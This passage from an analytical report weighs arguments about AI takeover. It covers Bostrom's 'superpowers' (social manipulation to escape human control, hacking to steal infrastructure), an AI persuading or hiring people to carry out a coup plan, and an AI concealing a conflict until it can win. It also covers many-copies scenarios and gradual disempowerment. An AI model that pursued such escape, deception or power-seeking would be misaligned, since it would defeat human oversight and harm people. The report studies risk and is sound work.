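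The first of Premise 1's two parts is that we can create a system with more *G* than we have. The estimate of 26 percent makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, because a system that leads a quarter of a leading company's research must have much of the relevant ability. It doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than the people supervising it, and Anthropic said in June that no AI system could yet design its own successor fully autonomously. But the process could begin before then, with people and AI together as the system that creates the next one. Chalmers allows for this by counting people with technological extensions to their minds as a possible first stage.

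The estimate provides much less evidence about the second part, strict tracking, because a share of work doesn't measure ability. Claude's share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but it can't quadruple again, since it can't exceed 100 percent. To test strict tracking, we would have to compare several generations of AI systems that do research and measure how much each improves the next, given the same computing power and human help. If a system twice as good at research produced a successor only slightly better than itself, AI could lead all of the research without causing an explosion.

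A figure for AI research can't establish premise 2, which is about other capacities. Better AI researchers could presumably build systems that are better at mathematics, where a program can check many of the answers. Whether they could do the same for persuasion or manual dexterity depends partly on how quickly they could get good data. Kelly calls the belief that progress lacks only intelligence "thinkism". Experiments on living cells take days or years, and he argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. AI could ease this limit by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once. But where progress requires new observations, an increase in research ability may improve the other capacity only as fast as the experiments allow.

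## Superiority in a few decisive domains

A machine might be able to take control from people without being better than them at everything, so several arguments for catastrophic risk from AI name particular abilities. An area of ability is a decisive domain if superiority in it would let an agent take or keep control over others. Strategy and persuasion are the usual candidates.

A short list of abilities makes dominance much easier to reach, because the machine only has to lead in those abilities. But anyone using such a list has to explain why those abilities are decisive and why the machine's weaknesses elsewhere wouldn't limit it.

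### What the arguments compare, and with whom

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on the book, lists them with their uses in a takeover:

- intelligence amplification, for making the system itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
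- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. The best hacker in the world doesn't have the hacking superpower if everyone else's security teams could keep up by working together. We can make this comparison one ability at a time, so it requires a threshold for each ability but no way of weighing hacking against persuasion. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence, one of which is a quantity on a single dimension. Even if that is right, it doesn't undermine the list of superpowers, because the list doesn't use the single dimension.

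The superpowers have to be so large because real agents have opponents. An unopposed agent would need much less ability. Bostrom imagines a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated agent that nobody opposes, and asks which abilities would let it take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks present human intelligence would be enough, as would some sets of abilities that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

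*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a lower threshold. It argues from six premises to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the first premise concerns systems with "advanced capability", meaning that they outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people.

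Carlsmith requires only some set of such tasks. One system could qualify through engineering and another through persuasion, without either having to rank above the other. The later premises concern the combined effect of all the systems that seek power, so no single system needs every ability. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks comparisons are still possible, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

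"The best humans" are usually different people for different tasks. Suppose the best strategist scores 0.95 at strategy and 0.3 at persuasion, and the best persuader has the reverse scores. A system that scores 0.9 at both doesn't meet Carlsmith's condition on either task, but it may be more dangerous than either person because it combines the two skills. The condition is a reasonable warning sign, but a system could be dangerous without meeting it.

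*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post from 2025, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This takes the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting how people and groups will behave, persuading, delegating, building coalitions, and making plans that span years and adapt when things change. The post predicts that existential risks from AI agents will not arise before agents match humans at these skills, but probably will soon after.

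In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a much broader definition. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is guessing what you will observe before you observe it, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Steering is close to what this report calls optimization power. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem where human performance can be improved on, which is nearly dominance over a very large class of problems. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a squirrel still being better with acorns, and the condition about room for improvement excludes games such as noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly.

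Some arguments compare the countries or companies that control AI systems. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.) describes a "dominance doctrine", where "dominance" means power over rivals. According to this view, AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing, and military technology, so that the leader can easily disarm its opponents.

| Argument | What it compares | With whom | Structure it needs |
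|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | Each of six abilities | The rest of civilization combined | A threshold for each ability |
| Carlsmith | Some set of tasks that grant power | The best humans at each task | Dominance over that set |
| *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | Strategic action in the real world | The best human groups | A comparison in one broad domain |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly all prediction and steering | Any human | Something close to dominance over a large class |
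| The "dominance doctrine" | AI research and military technology | Rival states or companies | A lead in two domains |

None of these arguments requires a total ranking of minds. They differ in whom the machine has to beat, and the gap between the best human and all humans together depends on the task. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an example where the gap is small. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first AI to solve a 10 has passed both the best human and all of humanity. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. An AI somewhat better than the project's best scientist could have shortened the work but couldn't have done it alone.

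The choice of opponent therefore involves a trade-off. It is hard to see how people would stop a system that outdoes all of civilization at strategy, but we have little evidence about when such a system might exist. A system that outdoes the best individual strategist is much easier to imagine, but it is much less clear that it would win.

### The three agents again

Agents A and B were incomparable when strategy, persuasion and manual dexterity all counted. Suppose the best humans score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95 on these tasks.

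| | Strategy | Persuasion | Manual dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Best humans | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

If only strategy and persuasion are decisive, A dominates B, C and the best humans. A meets Carlsmith's condition on these two tasks, while B and C don't beat the best humans at anything. But A lacks Bostrom's strategizing superpower if all of humanity together would score 0.95 at strategy.

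If dexterity is added to the list, A and the best humans are incomparable again, because A is far less dexterous. Anyone who thinks A is a threat to humans must believe either that its plans require no manual work or that A can get that work done some other way.

### Hiring the missing hands

The usual answer is that A can get someone else to do the work. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI that is worse than people at physically solving Rubik's Cubes, which doesn't matter because the AI can pay or persuade them to do it. Similarly, the head of a construction company doesn't need to be good at laying bricks.

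Suppose a job needs a good plan and then skilled manual work, and the steps succeed or fail independently. If A does both steps itself, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. B working alone succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If A plans the job and has a 0.8 chance of persuading B to do the manual part, the probability of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. A therefore overtakes B without improving its dexterity, as long as its chance of persuading B is above two thirds.

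One ability can also substitute for another through several steps. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out that an AI with the social manipulation superpower could get human researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money might achieve the same with ordinary social skills, and it could get the money by hacking or by being economically productive. In Bostrom's own takeover scenario, the system starts with skill at improving itself and uses it to build the superpowers it lacks. If substitution works this well, strength in any one of several decisive domains could be enough, because the AI could use it to gain or make up for the others.

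Hiring works best when a refusal does no harm. Suppose the job takes three helpers, and A has to persuade each of them separately. With one attempt per helper, A's chance of success falls to 0.41, which is worse than B's. If A can make a second, independent attempt with a new candidate whenever someone refuses, the chance rises to 0.72. Someone who needs Rubik's Cubes solved can ask as many people as necessary, but someone planning a coup may not get a second attempt, because the first person to refuse can call the police.

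Another discussion on *Superintelligence 8* describes a case in which a missing ability blocks the plan. One reader worried about an AI that could only trade shares, but did it so well that it collected trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on anything. Another replied that governments would shut down electronic trading before one participant got that far, and people would have to buy shares in person with signed paperwork. The fortune exists only as long as other people recognize it. To keep it, the trader would need political skill or enough secrecy to avoid a reaction. It could try to hire lobbyists, but it would have to know that it needed them, choose good ones and start before the markets closed.

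An AI also can't keep hiring people for their dexterity if its plan gets rid of them. A hostile AI that runs on human-operated power stations can't kill the operators and keep running. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* allows for this. It describes people first becoming "more like pawns than players", and losing the resources they need to survive only when machines can do their manual work. The AI would still need dexterity, but it could get people to build the machines that provide it. That would take time, and the plan would fail if people noticed and refused.

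Substitution therefore works best when many people have the missing ability, will sell it, and don't need to know what it is for. It works less well for trust, legal rights and secrecy, which are hard to buy from strangers.

### Strategic skill is also many skills

A critic of single scales could also object to ranking systems by strategic skill. Military strategy, coalition building and persuasion are different abilities, and a system that leads in one can trail in another. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* concedes that strategic skill isn't a single capability "any more than 'intelligence' is", and that its proposed threshold is as vague as others. It defends the threshold as closer to what matters than "artificial general intelligence", which may require many irrelevant abilities.

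A better reply is that we can judge a struggle for control by which side ends up in charge, without deciding how much persuasion counts relative to planning. But the matches against KataGo showed that winning can depend on the opponent. An AI that outmanoeuvres every company might still lose to an intelligence agency that has studied its habits, so "better than the best groups" has to mean better than each group it might face.

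The outcome also depends on resources. One commenter imagined a small AI agent on a laptop, with no goals compatible with ours and no special restrictions, and assumed humanity hadn't lost yet. The post's author agreed. An agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act as effectively as the most capable human groups, and an AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power.

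The definition therefore measures an agent's competence and its situation together. This makes it more relevant to danger, since a brilliant prisoner in a secure cell controls very little. It also means that being "strategically superhuman" nearly implies being "able to take control". If an agent with its actual resources is better than the best human groups at getting its way, we can expect it to get its way when they oppose it. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone will build such an agent and give it access to what it needs.

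### People with AI tools

Grace also calls human-level capability a moving target, because people keep getting new tools. An AI agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people always have AI tools nearly as good as AI agents, the agents may never get an overwhelming lead.

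Grace names three advantages that an agent might keep over a person with tools. First, there may be no tool with the same ability. Second, an agent can take its final goal into account at every step, while a tool that does one part of a job can't. Third, using your own ability is quicker than using a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone can use a calculator for a large financial decision. So Grace expects agents to have the greatest advantage in fast-moving situations and less in large, slow projects such as advanced science.

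A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* suggested that keeping human capabilities ahead of AI's might be the most obvious way out of the danger. The author thought this was possible but didn't count on it, since AI systems could also use most of the methods that strengthen people, such as a new planning tool. Exceptions would have to improve people themselves, as brain-computer interfaces might.

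This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI can get the tools. People can refuse to sell it computing power and use AI systems they trust to watch the ones they don't. The advice to keep the bar high also helps only if those trusted systems really are on the human side.

### How much power intelligence buys

Grace's most general objection is that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI may start with little of any of them. If Charlotte has more control than David today, she may well have an even larger share tomorrow. Grace distinguishes this from the claim that Charlotte will overtake David because she is more intelligent, even though he starts with more of everything else.

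As evidence, Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The largest differences in power between people don't seem to follow intelligence at all. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that most of the growth in brain size came before humans and brought no comparable gain in power. So a supercomputer might be to us as a man is to a mouse, or as an elephant is to a mouse.

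Grace also doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American has the discoveries of millions of people and a society that coordinates their work. By this account, an AI as smart as a person would be nearly powerless without access to society, and people could limit that access by denying it property, a vote or a job. Grace nevertheless thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so they may gain much the same power by a different route.

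The evidence about IQ seems weak against arguments based on specific abilities. Income isn't the same as control, IQ tests don't measure coalition building, and the gap between two employees is small compared with the gap these arguments are about. Comparing species gives better evidence, but it supports both sides, since elephants don't rule gnats but people do decide what happens to elephants.

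Grace raises a more troublesome point about headroom, which is how much room for improvement a task leaves. An AI can't be much better than people at a task they already do nearly perfectly, or at one that neither people nor AIs can do well. Weather is chaotic, so an AI probably couldn't forecast it much further ahead than people can. If politics is similar, a brilliant ten-year plan may fail as often as an ordinary one. In contests, better attacks can also lead to better defences. Grace imagines superhuman prosecutors facing superhuman defence lawyers, with little change in the verdicts. Persuasion and strategy could have a lot of headroom or very little, but people who list decisive domains usually assume they have a lot.

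Corporations are a test of these arguments. Their goals differ from the public's, and they can do things far beyond any individual, but we don't generally expect them to disempower humanity. Grace mentions obvious differences from AI, such as that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, and replies that the argument about AI should then state those differences. Carlsmith does so in part, noting that human abilities and values constrain corporations in ways that wouldn't apply to an organization made up entirely of AIs.

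### Giving up a queen

Resources can beat skill, and chess lets us measure how large an advantage in resources this takes. Strong players sometimes give "odds", meaning they start without some of their pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated Elo rating of 3549, with the engine giving odds. Titotal's rating was about 1100, which gave a nominal one in 1.3 million chance of winning an equal game.

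- When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.
- When it played without its two bishops, they won two games each.
- When it played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one.
- When it played without a knight, titotal lost every time.

The method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible, because an extra queen matters more when fewer pieces remain. Removing one of Stockfish's rooks helped less than the rook's nominal value suggests, since a rook usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

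titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's fight against a superintelligent AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. In Miles's view there is no point in discussing the details, because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal's results refute this as a general rule. Superior skill at the decisive activity, even by more than 2,400 rating points, isn't enough if the other side starts with a large enough advantage.

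But Stockfish is a poor choice for this experiment because it looks for the best move against an opponent as strong as itself. When every move loses to perfect play, it may give up a piece to delay the loss, even though a human would probably have missed the threat. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project trained versions of that engine specifically to play with missing pieces. These versions choose moves that score well against opponents of human strength, according to a reply in Kaufman (2024), *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

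The change made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in 2024 in which Leela played fast games without a knight. The grandmaster David Navara beat a version without the special training. Nine months later, a version with the training beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Joel Benjamin then won a match of slow games, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

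| Date | Leela's missing pieces | Opponent | Opponent's basic time per game | Opponent's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 minutes | 70% |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly 3 minutes | 32% |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes | Over 50% |
| May 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes | 12.5% |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes | 32% |
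| November 2025 | Rook | Club players and masters | 90 minutes | 29% |
| March 2026 | Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes | 59% |

Nakamura is one of the best fast chess players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he also drew a match of very fast games in which Leela played without a queen. His score of 12.5 percent when Leela played without a knight was still better than that of other players in the world's top 50. According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, they had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a single win.

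The opponents in November 2025 were weaker, with an average rating of 2166, but they had time to think and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing quickly and without a rook, won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 percent on the website's measure of accuracy, and some people lost with over 90 percent. The same source estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow games when Leela lacks a rook, and about 2600 when it lacks a knight.

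In the most recent challenge, Leela gave up its queen in exchange for the opponent's knight. Strong players made several attempts at various fast speeds, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14. The runner-up, an International Master, lost 25 to 32. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so even one extra second per move helped people a great deal.

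Time is also a resource, perhaps as important as the pieces. The team behind these versions of Leela compared its fast and slow games without a rook, and estimates that the extra time improved human play by about 600 rating points. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) equates each point of material with about 70 rating points, so a queen, at nine points, is worth about 630. Having an hour and a half to think instead of three minutes was therefore worth, very roughly, as much as a queen.

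In these results, the same advantage in resources makes up for different gaps in skill. An amateur rated about 1100 easily beat Stockfish when it played without its queen. By December 2025, a person needed nearly the strength of an International Master to break even with Leela in fast games under the same handicap. The value of the missing piece depends on how well the engine predicts human mistakes, how long people can think and how well they use their advantage. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

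Some handicaps are still too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela, after several attempts, when it had no bishops or knights. The post's figures, drawn from online games, probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, and many copy Leela's speed and play too fast.

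It is hard to say what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict between people and an AI. titotal notes that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side. In chess, both players can see from the start that a queen is missing, and pieces can't change sides. A reader added that an intelligent AI wouldn't let people discover the conflict until it was sure of winning. But people's starting advantage could be far greater than a queen. If they discover a hostile AI early, the AI may depend on them for electricity and computers while the world's armies are against it.

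The chess results are evidence that intelligence doesn't always win, and that people who rely on a large material advantage can badly overestimate how safe it makes them. For an AI with superior strategy, the crucial questions are how much it controls at the start and how much more it can gain before anyone resists.

### Many ordinary minds

Some arguments for AI risk don't require a system that is better than people at any decisive ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that are only about as capable as people. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

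Suppose training a model takes 10³⁰ operations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as many operations, it could run about 3 million, which is still more than the number of soldiers in most armies.

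Such a population could do research, earn money, recruit human allies and look for places where people couldn't shut it down. This argument depends on each copy being able to do roughly what a capable person can, and on how many copies there are. It still matters which abilities they have, because if all hundred million systems lack a skill, their number doesn't make up for it. They would also have to work together against people. Grace points out that the outcome depends on what share of all thinking is done by AI systems, and how much of that thinking serves their own goals instead of their assigned tasks. If they do most of their work as intended and people check it, even a very large population may gain little power for itself.

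In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever plans to take it. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, but also because these institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

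If AI systems become cheaper or better at most of this work, those reasons weaken. Each replacement can make sense to the person who decides on it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may rely on AI for advice because its rivals do. Amadori and colleagues describe the same process as gradually handing over control, and note that competition makes it especially likely in military settings. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist. People with less economic importance have less political influence, so they struggle more to pass laws that protect their incomes.

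The comparison is between a person and a machine in each job, at current prices. A machine that is slightly worse than a person but costs a hundredth as much can still replace that person. Nobody has to rank the machines against one another, and none of them has to be a better strategist than the best humans.

The weak point is the assumption that people won't act in time. This process would be slower and more visible than a takeover, and voters would still have considerable power early on. Grace also observes that the income from AI work would normally go to the systems' owners, so some people could remain powerful after most had lost their influence. But competition could force those owners to leave every important decision to AI systems they can't check, in which case they might have little real control despite owning nearly everything.
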